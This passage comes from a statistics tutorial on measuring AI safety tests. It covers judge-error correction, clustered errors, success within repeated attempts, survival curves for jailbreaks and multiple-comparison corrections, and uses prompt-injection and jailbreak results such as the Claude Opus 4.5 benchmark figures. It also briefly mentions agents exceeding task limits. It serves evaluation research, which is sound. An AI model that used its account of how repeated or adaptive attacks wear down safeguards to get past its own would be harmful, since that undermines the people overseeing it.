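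The bias shrinks as the true value moves away from the limit. It is 0.08 standard errors when the true value is one standard error above zero, and less than 0.01 when it is two above. Safety tests are prone to this bias because developers hope for true rates close to zero and often divide their tests into many small categories.

Clamping rates before subtracting them also distorts the estimated change. In the example with 200 requests, attack success fell from 12% to 3.75% of measured trials. If the judge had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 in both runs, the corrected rates would be 8.2% and −1.5%, a fall of 9.7 points. Clamping the second rate to 0 first would reduce the fall to 8.2 points and make the safeguard look less effective.

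Clamping is harmless as the last step before display, as long as the raw value appears too, for example as "0% (raw estimate −3.5%)". Analysts should use unclamped values for any averaging, subtracting or testing. When Rosin and colleagues combine population groups, they average the observed rates, apply the correction once to the result, and then clamp.

*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assigned task, also clamps its judge-corrected violation rate, but it uses the uncorrected rate in its main results and the corrected one only as a check. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of how much reviews of scientific papers overlap, reports raw and corrected rates side by side. Its judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. At those values, the correction lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2.1% but leaves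 20% almost unchanged, so readers most need the raw figure when the rate is low.

### Zeros on the log-odds scale

Some analyses use log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of the rate $p$. A rate of 0 is an ordinary result, but its log odds are minus infinity. Software often avoids the infinity by replacing 0 with a small number such as 0.01 or 0.001. This is also clamping, and the analyst's choice of number largely determines the size of the effect.

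Suppose attacks succeed in 6 of 50 trials without a safeguard and in none of 50 with it. The log odds without the safeguard are −1.99.

| Zero replaced by | Log odds with safeguard | Change | Fall in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.60 | −2.60 | 14-fold |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | −4.91 | 136-fold |

The two rows describe the same 100 trials, so the data can't justify preferring the larger effect. A few replaced zeros could outweigh all the other results in an average over several kinds of attack.

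A fixed replacement can also cause a lasting bias. If the true rate is 0.1% and the software replaces everything below 1% with 1%, the estimate will stay near 1% however many trials the team runs. Ushio and colleagues point out this problem for a quantity that their formulas divide by, and they let the threshold shrink in proportion to the number of trials instead.

A common alternative for log odds is to add half a success and half a failure to each group, which also makes the result depend on the number of trials. Zero successes in 50 trials then count as about 1%, and zero in 500 as about 0.1%. Replacing 0 with 0.001 after 50 trials therefore implies roughly the precision of a test ten times as large.

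Adding the halves to both groups in the example gives a 15-fold fall in the odds, with a 95% interval from a 270-fold fall to a slight rise. The interval is rough because the normal approximation works poorly with a count of zero, but its width shows that 50 trials per group give very little information about the size of the fall. Reporting 6 of 50 and 0 of 50, each with a Wilson interval, avoids the replacement.

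## Repeated attempts and survival over time

The intervals so far assume that trials are independent, but repeated attempts at the same request are not. Suppose a team tries each of 20 requests ten times and 24 of the 200 attempts succeed, the same 12% as in the original example without the safeguard. Six of the requests succeed 8, 7, 4, 3, 1 and 1 times, and the other 14 never succeed.

### Why repeats count for less

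Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single trial and $\rho$ the correlation between two trials of the same request. The average of $m$ trials of one request has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

If $\rho$ is 0, repeats are as good as new requests. If $\rho$ is 1, ten repeats tell the team no more than one. The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective number of independent trials. In these data $\rho$ is about 0.5, so

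$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{200}{1+9\times 0.5} \approx 36.$$

Extra repeats soon add little. With 20 requests and $\rho = 0.5$, the effective number cannot exceed 20/0.5 = 40, however many times each request is tried. At ten tries per request it is 36, and doubling the number of requests would raise it to 73.

A clustered standard error accounts for the correlation without a separate estimate of $\rho$. Miller's version starts from the ordinary standard error and adds a term for outcomes in the same group that deviate from the average together. When all $K$ requests have the same number of repeats, this amounts to calculating a success rate $\hat p_i$ for each request and treating those rates as the data:

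$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i(\hat p_i-\bar p)^2}{K(K-1)}}.$$

The $K-1$ is a small correction for having few requests. For the 20 requests, this gives 5.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 from the formula for 200 independent trials.

Miller applied the clustered formula to MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and got a standard error 1.88 times as large as the ordinary one. That implies a $\rho$ of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem.

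Requests in attack tests can differ at least as much. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, a baseline attacker and defender met 50 times in each of 21 scenarios, for 1,050 trials. The attacker won more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% in nine, including three where it never won. The smallest spread in win rates consistent with these figures gives a $\rho$ of about 0.27, so the 1,050 trials are equivalent to at most about 75 independent ones, and possibly little more than 21.

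### These requests or new ones

The clustered standard error measures how much the result would vary with 20 new requests. If the team reran the test on the same 20, the easy requests would still be easy, and only chance in each attempt would change the result. The standard error from that chance alone is 1.7 points.

| What the 12% is meant to describe | Standard error | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
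| These 20 requests | 1.7 points | 8.7% to 15.3% |
| New requests of the same kind | 5.4 points | 1.4% to 22.6% |
| Neither (200 trials treated as independent) | 2.3 points | 7.5% to 16.5% |

The pooled interval in the last row is too wide for the first purpose and much too narrow for the second. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) cites a study of AI coding tests by Zhou and colleagues that found the same pattern, with errors of about a factor of two in each direction. Ye also describes an extreme case in which a model always solves half of a benchmark's problems and never solves the rest, so it scores exactly 50% every time. The pooled formula still gives that score a margin of error.

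The narrow interval suits a comparison of two models on the same published benchmark, or an audit of a fixed list. A developer who says that attacks of this kind rarely work needs the wide interval, because that claim also covers requests that weren't tested. The simple normal approximation is poor with so few requests, so the team could instead put the effective number, 36, into the Wilson formula, which gives 5% to 26%.

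### Success within k attempts

For an attacker who can try again, the chance of at least one success matters more than the success rate per attempt, and it can be much higher. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition in which people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. Only about 3.4% of the attempts succeeded, but for each of the 22 models, at least one attempt succeeded on every type of forbidden behaviour tested.

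The ASR within $k$ attempts is the share of requests on which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a team makes $n$ attempts on a request and $c$ of them succeed, an unbiased estimate for that request is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ include no success. Averaging the result over requests gives the overall rate. Ye credits the estimator to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues. In tests of ability, the same quantity is called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct.

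```python
from math import comb

def asr_within(k, successes, n):
    per_request = [1 - comb(n - c, k) / comb(n, k) for c in successes]
    return sum(per_request) / len(per_request)

counts = [8, 7, 4, 3, 1, 1] + [0] * 14
print(asr_within(5, counts, 10))    # about 0.245
```

The formula needs all $n$ attempts on every request, so it does not work if the team stops at the first success. Putting the observed rate $c/n$ into $1-(1-p)^k$ for each request gives a result that is too low on average, because that expression is concave in $p$ and random errors in $c/n$ therefore tend to lower it. With five attempts, this method gives 22.9% instead of 24.5%.

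A much larger error comes from pooling the requests first. The table compares the unbiased estimate with $1-(1-0.12)^k$.

| Attempts | Unbiased estimate | Pooled formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 5 | 24.5% | 47.2% |
| 10 | 30% | 72.1% |

When requests differ in their chance of success, the pooled formula overstates the share that succeed at least once in several attempts. It assumes that every request has a 12% chance of success on each attempt, but most of the successes come from a few requests that succeed often, and repeat successes on the same request don't increase the share.

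A developer might accept that overestimate as cautious, but the same mistake produces an underestimate when someone works backwards. From a success rate of 30% within ten attempts, the pooled formula implies a single-attempt rate of 3.5%, less than a third of the real 12%.

False alarms by the judge also accumulate with repeated attempts, since each reply is another chance for one. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, independently each time, a model that gives only harmless replies will appear to fail on 18% of requests within ten attempts and on 87% within a hundred.

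Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) retested several published attacks with a stricter rule: they asked the judge for ten verdicts and counted a success only if all ten were "harmful". Success rates were 12 to 24 points lower than with a single verdict. They did not fall when the judge's randomness was switched off, so inconsistent verdicts caused the drop. The test set had only ten prompts, and one changed prompt moved a rate by ten points. Repeating the judge also can't remove an error that it makes every time, so a person has to check the flagged replies to find such errors.

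### What an attempt was for Claude Opus 4.5

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published a chart of how well the model resisted prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribes the attack success rates as 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred. Applied to the 4.7% rate, the pooled formula gives 38% at ten attempts and 99% at a hundred.

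These figures have also circulated under the wrong label. VentureBeat, a technology news site, presented them as results for coding. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which fits the system card, the technical document that Anthropic published with the model. The card says that Gray Swan measured success at one, ten and a hundred attempts on its Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. It reports coding separately, at one and 200 attempts:

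| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | One attempt | More attempts | Pooled formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| ART benchmark | 4.7% | 63.0% within 100 | 99% |
| Coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% within 200 | 45% |
| Coding, standard thinking | 0.7% | 17.5% within 200 | 75% |
| Computer use, standard thinking | 0.71% | 28.6% within 200 | 76% |

A reader who mistook 4.7% for the single-attempt rate in coding would overstate that rate by a factor of about 7 or 16, depending on whether the model used extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before answering.

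An "attempt" also means something different in the two tests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the original ART benchmark as 4,700 attacks saved from the competition and aimed at 44 types of behaviour. For Opus 4.5, Gray Swan used a subset that had worked on several models, so each attempt was an attack written before the test. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker had 200 attempts to refine its approach, so later attempts could build on earlier failures. In all three cases, this attacker succeeded far less often than the pooled formula predicts, although it might be expected to do better because the formula assumes no learning. This suggests that some targets were much harder than others and that the attacker could not overcome them by learning from its failures.

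The computer-use results also show that a large number of attempts can cover very few targets. All the 200-attempt rates in that table of the system card, including those for another model, are multiples of one fourteenth, so there were probably only 14 targets. With extended thinking, Opus 4.5 had a 0% attack success rate even after 200 attempts on each target, and Anthropic describes the model as having fully saturated the benchmark. But the Wilson interval for 0 of 14 reaches 21.5%, so if the 14 targets represent a larger set, the attacker might still break about one in five of that set within 200 attempts.

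Anthropic's browser test could mislead a reader in the other direction. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, but the success rate is the percentage of individual attacks that worked. Anthropic reports a rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without added safeguards and 1.4% with the newest ones. A reader could easily mistake 1.4% for the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, which is probably higher.

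The pooled formula's error is smaller when rates are very low and attempts are few. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives figures for newer models on another benchmark. The attack success rate for Opus 5 rose from 0.2% on one attempt to 2.0% within 15, while the formula predicts 3.0%. For Opus 4.8, the rate rose from 0.5% to 5.5%, while the formula predicts 7.2%.

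### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates support a claim about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, if they meet two conditions. It must make sense to compare the underlying probabilities (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its own probability accurately (measurement validity). Judge errors that differ between models violate the second condition. Counting attempts differently for the two rates violates the first, even if the judge is perfect.

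Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a paper that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack and 31% for an established one, both against Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. The new attack generated 392 replies per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. The attack succeeded if that reply was harmful, which is nearly the same as counting a success if any of the 392 was harmful. The older attack generated one reply per request. A request that produces a harmful reply on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the paper's comparison to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the standard treatment.

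The 89% and 31% are not evidence of a real difference between the attacks, although there may be one. To find out what the extra replies had contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues generated 49 replies to each of 100 requests under each of 49 text-generation settings. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% under almost all settings, but the success rate within 49 attempts rose substantially under settings that made replies more varied. Under those settings, many requests became slightly less likely to succeed on any one try, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. This barely changed the average, but even a small chance per try makes at least one success in 49 tries much more likely.

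Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study of 17 attacks on that model had reported 88% for the best attack, also within about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the other attacks in the earlier study scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues reasonably conclude that a new attack assessed over many attempts should have to beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

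Even when attacks are compared at the same number of attempts, the choice of that number can determine which has the higher success rate. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. One had the higher success rate on a single attempt, but by 15 attempts the other did. Reporting the whole curve of success rate against number of attempts, or at least the rates at one low and one high number, would reveal such a reversal.

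### Predicting beyond the attempts made

Thousands of attempts per request are expensive, so Feng and colleagues try to predict the rate from about a hundred. They assume that the requests' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which they estimate from the number of successes on each request. For large $N$, the share of requests that survive $N$ attempts is then approximately

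$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This falls much more slowly than the pooled formula's $(1-p)^N$. With $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=4$, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the single-attempt rate is 9.1%. After 100 attempts about 26% of requests would still survive, whereas the pooled formula would leave fewer than one in 10,000.

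Their preferred version used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66.) This is a tenfold extrapolation on the attacks they studied, and they warn that the fitted parameters are specific to one set of requests, one attack, one model and one judge.

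The ART figures for Opus 4.5 show how extrapolation can fail with less data. A Beta distribution that matches 4.7% at one attempt and 33.6% at ten predicts 85% at a hundred, but the reported figure was 63.0%. If the rate at ten attempts had been 29%, the same calculation would have predicted 68%, so an error of under five points at ten attempts can change the prediction at a hundred by 17 points. The Beta model may also be wrong for this benchmark, where each attempt was a different saved attack. It implies that attacks on every request eventually succeed, which overstates the long-run rate if some requests never yield a success.

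Ye takes the stricter view that when $k$ is much larger than the number of attempts made, the data alone give only a useful lower bound, and any narrower prediction depends on the assumed distribution. In the example with 20 requests, the attack broke six, so at least 30% can be broken. The other 14 each survived ten attempts. A request with a 5% chance of breaking on each attempt would survive ten attempts 60% of the time, but would almost certainly break within a hundred. The success rate within a hundred attempts could therefore be close to 30% or close to 100%.

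### When some runs end early

So far every request has had its full number of attempts, but in practice errors cut some runs short. Suppose a team allows up to five attempts on each of 10 requests and stops attempting a request once it breaks. Two requests break at the first attempt. Errors end the runs for two others before the second attempt. One request breaks at the third attempt, and the remaining five don't break in any of their five attempts.

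The five that held out are censored after five attempts, meaning that they had not broken by then, and the two lost runs are censored after one. The Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard method from medical research, uses each run for as long as it lasted. At each attempt it takes the share of requests still in the test that did not break, and it multiplies these shares together:

$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

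where $n_i$ is the number of requests that faced attempt $i$ and $d_i$ the number that broke.

| Attempt | Requests tested | Broke | Share that held | Survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 80% |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 6/6 | 80% |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 67% |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5/5 | 67% |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5/5 | 67% |

Under simpler rules, survival is 70% if the team counts the lost runs as survivors, 50% if it counts them as broken, and 62.5% if it drops them. Dropping them gives too low a figure because it ignores that both lost requests survived the first attempt, while keeping the two others that broke on that attempt.

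Kaplan-Meier assumes that the lost requests would later have broken at the same rate as requests that had survived the same number of attempts and stayed in the test. Here one of the six remaining requests later broke, so the method in effect counts a third of a break for the two lost requests. The assumption is reasonable if a server fault caused the losses. It fails if long, detailed replies tend to crash the connection, because the lost runs would then be the ones about to break. The team could not detect this from the curve and would have to report the range of 50% to 70% instead.

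Sampling error is much larger in so small a test. Greenwood's formula, the usual one for this estimator, gives a standard error of

$$\hat S\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{d_i}{n_i(n_i-d_i)}} = 0.667\sqrt{\frac{2}{10\times8}+\frac{1}{6\times5}} \approx 0.16,$$

or 16 percentage points. It treats the requests as independent of each other, so several variants of one request would need a clustered version.

If no run ends early, the curve finishes at one minus the ASR, and all it adds is information about *when* requests break.

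### Survival studies of language models

*Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) is an example of a study with no lost runs. Topol sent 60 harmful prompts to each of three small open models, repeating each prompt word for word until an attempt succeeded or ten had failed.

| Model | Survival after 5 attempts | Survival after 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
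| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 92% | 90% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 57% | 48% |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 97% | 93% |

A log-rank test, which compares whole survival curves, shows a clear difference between Phi-3 and the other two models but no significant difference between Llama and Qwen (p = 0.48). In a separate check, the judge disagreed with human labels on 17% of 749 replies, so the survival levels are less certain than the order of the models.

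Topol also reports a median time to jailbreak of two attempts for Phi-3. But 57% of its prompts were still unbroken after five attempts, so the median over all prompts must be more than five. Llama's reported median is also two, although 90% of its prompts never broke. The medians evidently cover only the prompts that broke, and a reader who took them at face value would think that half of all prompts break by the second attempt.

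The hazard is the chance that a request breaks at a given attempt, if it has survived until then. For Phi-3, the hazard falls over time. Topol interprets its high early values as a window in which the model's safeguards weaken. But the protocol uses fresh conversations, so the model should have no memory of earlier attempts. A mixture of requests that break easily and requests that don't would produce a falling hazard without any change in the model, because the easy ones break first and leave the test. In the example with 20 requests, the hazard falls from 12% at the first attempt to 6% at the second and 1.4% at the tenth, though each request's own chance of breaking stays the same.

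Within a single conversation, earlier turns can affect later ones. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, studied nine models over 36,951 turns. Each conversation began with a question that the model answered correctly, followed by up to eight messages that challenged the answer. The event was the first wrong answer, so the study measures how long models keep a correct answer when challenged, rather than how well they resist harmful requests.

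They compared several ways to predict when a model would first answer wrongly. The best put about 87% of comparable pairs of conversations in the right order. A sudden change of subject between messages sharply raised the hazard, while a large total amount of change over the conversation appeared to protect the model. The apparent protection may partly result from how change was measured. Some of their statistical models describe each conversation by its total change, and if that total stops at the first wrong answer, longer-lasting conversations will automatically have more of it. The Cox model, the most familiar of their methods, assumes that a factor multiplies the hazard by the same amount at every turn, and their checks showed that this was false for the main measures of change.

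*Helpful to a Fault* also uses a Cox model to estimate how the language of an attack changes the risk that an AI agent complies. The model gives each harmful goal its own baseline hazard and compares languages only within the same goal, so an easy goal can't make one language look more dangerous than another. Clustering addresses the same concern in a simple rate.

*SaFeR-Steer* reports that its trained models survive longer than the originals on every group of test dialogues, at two model sizes. Survival for the original models often drops below 50% within ten turns. The trained models still survive longer when the paper varies the safety score that counts as a failure.

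When fewer than half of the requests break, the median can't be reported. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), which follows agents for up to 20 steps, uses the restricted mean survival time instead. This is the area under the survival curve up to the limit. For the 10 requests above, it is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.67 + 0.67, or about 3.9 attempts out of a possible five. Two tests can be compared on this figure only if they have the same limit.

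*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) studies how many replies a model can generate to a given prompt before one is unsafe. For well-behaved models, this number may be too large to observe in practice, so the method gives a lower bound for each prompt, designed to hold for a stated share of prompts. Unlike most medical researchers, the testers control the censoring, because they decide how many replies to generate for each prompt. They can therefore allocate a fixed total budget of replies where it will tighten the bounds most.

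## Testing differences and correcting for many comparisons

In the 200-request example, 160 requests gave a result both with and without the safeguard. Attacks succeeded on 19 of these (11.9%) without the safeguard and on 6 (3.75%) with it. An attack can succeed on one try and fail on the next, so the rate could fall by chance even if the safeguard did nothing.

### One comparison

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no true difference. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The probability that the safeguard does nothing, which people often confuse with the p-value, also depends on how plausible it was before the test that the safeguard would work.

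Because both runs used the same requests, the team can use McNemar's test, which looks only at requests whose outcome changed. The attack succeeded both times on 3 requests and failed both times on 138, and these 141 favour neither condition. It succeeded only without the safeguard on 16 requests and only with it on 3. If the safeguard made no difference, each of these 19 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of 3 or fewer heads in 19 tosses is

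$$\frac{1+19+171+969}{2^{19}} \approx 0.0022.$$

Doubling this, to include results equally lopsided in the other direction, gives p ≈ 0.004. Luck alone would rarely produce such a split.

The exact test is conservative when few outcomes change. If five requests change and all five change in the same direction, p is 0.0625, so the test cannot reach 0.05. A variant called mid-p counts only half the probability of the observed split, and gives 0.0026 in the earlier example. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations with 15 to 100 items and recommends mid-p for a single paired comparison of pass/fail results.

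The team should also report the size of the fall. For paired pass/fail data, Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which adds 1 to each of the two counts of requests whose result changed and 2 to the total before applying the usual normal formula. In the example, the interval for the fall is 2.6 to 13.4 percentage points. The safeguard almost certainly helps on measured requests of this kind, but it could help a little or a lot.

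This test leaves out the 40 blank trials. Suppose the 5 attacks among them that had worked before worked again, and 3 of the other 35 were new successes. The split would become 16 to 6, and p would rise to 0.052. Eight successes among the blanks could therefore remove the statistical significance, although it would take 18 to remove the fall itself. (McNemar's test also assumes independent requests, so repeated attempts need the clustered methods of the previous section.)

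A p-value doesn't account for judge errors either. If the safeguard changes how often the judge is wrong, the test can show a significant difference where none exists. Arawjo therefore advises never running tests on a judge's raw scores. In the simulations, closer agreement between judge and humans reduced false positives for pass/fail verdicts but did not eliminate them. For many measures of agreement on rating scales, false positives were most common when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". The proposed remedy, prediction-powered inference, uses a random sample of human labels to estimate the judge's bias and corrects the test for it. Arawjo's software accepts as few as 15 human labels, but that is too few when successes are rare. At a 5% success rate, 15 replies would contain fewer than one success on average.

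### Overlapping intervals

On the 160 requests, the Wilson interval is 7.7% to 17.8% without the safeguard and 1.7% to 7.9% with it. These intervals overlap even though p is 0.004, so someone who compared them by eye would wrongly conclude that the test had found no difference.

The uncertainty of a difference is smaller than the sum of the two separate uncertainties, because both estimates are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions. For two independent estimates with the same standard error, the 95% intervals stop overlapping when the estimates are 3.92 standard errors apart, but a gap of 2.77 is already significant at the 5% level. Pairing the results by request often reduces the uncertainty further, because requests that are easy in both conditions cancel out.

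The overlap also doesn't show that two rates are equal. The two Claude Mythos Preview checkpoints that AISI tested completed its simulated network attack in 3 and 6 of 10 attempts. Because these were separate attempts, the right test is Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often a random division of the 9 successes between the two groups would be at least this uneven. It gives p = 0.37, which is no real evidence of a difference. It isn't evidence of equality either, because an interval for the difference runs from a 12-point fall to a 60-point rise.

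To claim that two rates are practically equal, a team has to decide beforehand how large a difference it would ignore, say 5 percentage points, and then show that the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin.

### Sixty comparisons

Suppose the team tests the safeguard on three models and 20 categories of harm, with one test for each combination, or cell. If the safeguard changes nothing anywhere, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

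$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%.$$

About three cells would look significant on average, as *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) also calculates for 60 tests.

The average of three false positives holds even if the tests are not independent, but the 95% chance of at least one assumes independence. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs. At least one pair was significant in 19.2% of 2,000 simulations, compared with the 26.5% expected from six independent tests. Tests that share a model tend to produce false positives together, so the false positives are concentrated in fewer simulations. Similarly, a group of neighbouring significant cells in a safety report may all come from a single chance fluctuation.

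### Choosing the family

A correction controls errors over a family of comparisons, so the team has to decide which tests belong in the family. A good rule from Zhang's (2026) draft textbook, *Multiplicity, Selection, and Modern Statistical Inference*, is that the reported claim determines the family. If the team claims only that the safeguard lowers attack success on one model overall, and named that test in advance, the family contains just that test. If it reports which of the 60 cells improved, all 60 tests belong to the family.

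The team could also treat each model's 20 categories as a separate family. This is reasonable if each customer uses one model and reads only that model's results. Each family allows up to a 5% chance of at least one false claim, so a regulator who reads all three sets would face up to a 14% chance if the sets were independent. Splitting the family after seeing the p-values would let the team weaken the correction.

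*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) declares two families of tests before looking at any p-values. One contains the $K-1$ comparisons between neighbours in a ranking of $K$ models, and the other contains all $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which tests a way of helping AI models edit code, states its families outcome by outcome, so a reader can check the stated size of a family, such as 15 tests.

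*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) corrects for eight highlighted comparisons but discloses that they were chosen after the results were available. This disclosure is useful because correcting for only eight tests is too weak if researchers picked them from a larger set because they looked interesting. The paper labels its remaining per-model tests as descriptive and does not correct them.

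A cell that the team never measured has no p-value and does not belong in the family of tests being corrected. Suppose attacks succeeded in 10 of 20 trials without the safeguard, all the replies with the safeguard were lost, and the software entered 0 of 20. Fisher's test gives p = 0.0004, which would remain significant after a strict correction for 60 tests, so a cell with no data could look like the strongest result in the report. If the software enters zeros for both conditions instead, p is 1, and counting the empty cell makes the correction stricter for the other tests. The team should exclude such cells from the number of tests and list them as not measured.

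If the team measured every request in a cell but no outcome changed, McNemar's test has no data to use, because it counts only changed outcomes. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback* likewise runs no test for a model whose results did not differ. The team can leave such a cell out of the family, because the number of changed outcomes does not indicate their direction, but the report should still show the cell's counts.

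### Three corrections on the same ten p-values

Suppose a smaller family of ten tests gives the p-values below, sorted from smallest to largest. Seven are under 0.05. Bold marks the p-values that are significant under each method's thresholds.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | **0.005** | **0.0050** | **0.005** |
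| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.005 | **0.0056** | **0.010** |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | **0.015** |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | **0.020** |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | **0.025** |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | **0.030** |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

**Bonferroni** divides 0.05 by the number of tests and applies the result, 0.005, to every p-value. Only 0.001 passes, so there is one finding.

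**Holm** compares the smallest p-value with the same threshold, 0.05/10. If it passes, Holm compares the next smallest with 0.05/9, the one after that with 0.05/8, and so on. At the first failure the procedure stops, and every remaining p-value fails too, even if it is below its own threshold. Here 0.0053 passes at 0.0056 but 0.009 fails at 0.0063, so there are two findings.

**Benjamini-Hochberg** gives the p-value at rank $i$ the threshold $0.05\,i/10$, finds the largest rank whose p-value meets its threshold, and declares everything up to that rank significant. Here that is rank 6, so there are six findings. A p-value can miss its own threshold and still count if one at a larger rank passes. For example, if the p-values at ranks 2 and 3 were both 0.011, rank 2 would miss its threshold of 0.010 but still count, because rank 3 would meet its threshold of 0.015.

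Standard Python libraries do all of this:

```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest, fisher_exact
from statsmodels.stats.multitest import multipletests

print(binomtest(3, 19, 0.5).pvalue)             # McNemar, 0.0044
print(fisher_exact([[0, 20], [10, 10]])[1])     # 0.00044

p = [0.001, 0.0053, 0.009, 0.012, 0.019,
     0.028, 0.041, 0.12, 0.35, 0.70]
for method in ["bonferroni", "holm", "fdr_bh"]:
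    print(method, multipletests(p, 0.05, method)[0].sum())   # 1, 2, 6
```

### What each method controls

Bonferroni and Holm control the familywise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in the family. With Bonferroni, if each of ten tests has at most a 0.5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is no more than the sum of those chances, which is at most 5%, however the tests depend on each other.

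Holm's method also limits the probability of any false positive to at most 5%. Suppose $m_0$ of the tests have no real difference behind them. When the method reaches the first of these, it can have passed only tests with real differences, so its threshold is at most $0.05/m_0$. A false positive therefore requires at least one of these $m_0$ tests to have a p-value below $0.05/m_0$. The probability of that is at most 5%, however the tests depend on one another. Holm never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni, so it is the better choice for a list of p-values.

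Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the findings. With ten tests and a cut-off of 0.028, chance alone would produce at most 0.28 false positives on average. There are six findings, so the estimated false share is 0.28/6, or 4.7%. Including the seventh result would raise it to 0.41/7, or 5.9%, which is over the limit. The limit applies to the average over many repetitions of the study, so the share in a single study can be higher. For example, one false positive among six findings is 17%.

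That guarantee requires independent tests or a kind of positive dependence. Zhang shows that one-sided tests on normally distributed estimates meet this condition if no two estimates are negatively correlated. For two-sided tests, statisticians widely believe the guarantee holds in more cases than they have proved. A stricter version, Benjamini-Yekutieli, works under any dependence. It divides every threshold by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m$, about 2.9 for ten tests, and finds only one difference in the example.

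With Benjamini-Hochberg, unlike Bonferroni and Holm, a team can also make a borderline result significant by adding comparisons with very small p-values. Suppose the team adds ten categories in which the safeguard obviously works, all with p-values near zero. The value 0.041 moves from rank 7 of 10 to rank 17 of 20, and its threshold rises from 0.035 to 0.0425, so the result becomes significant although its data are unchanged. Readers should be suspicious of a family that includes many comparisons where the effect is obvious.

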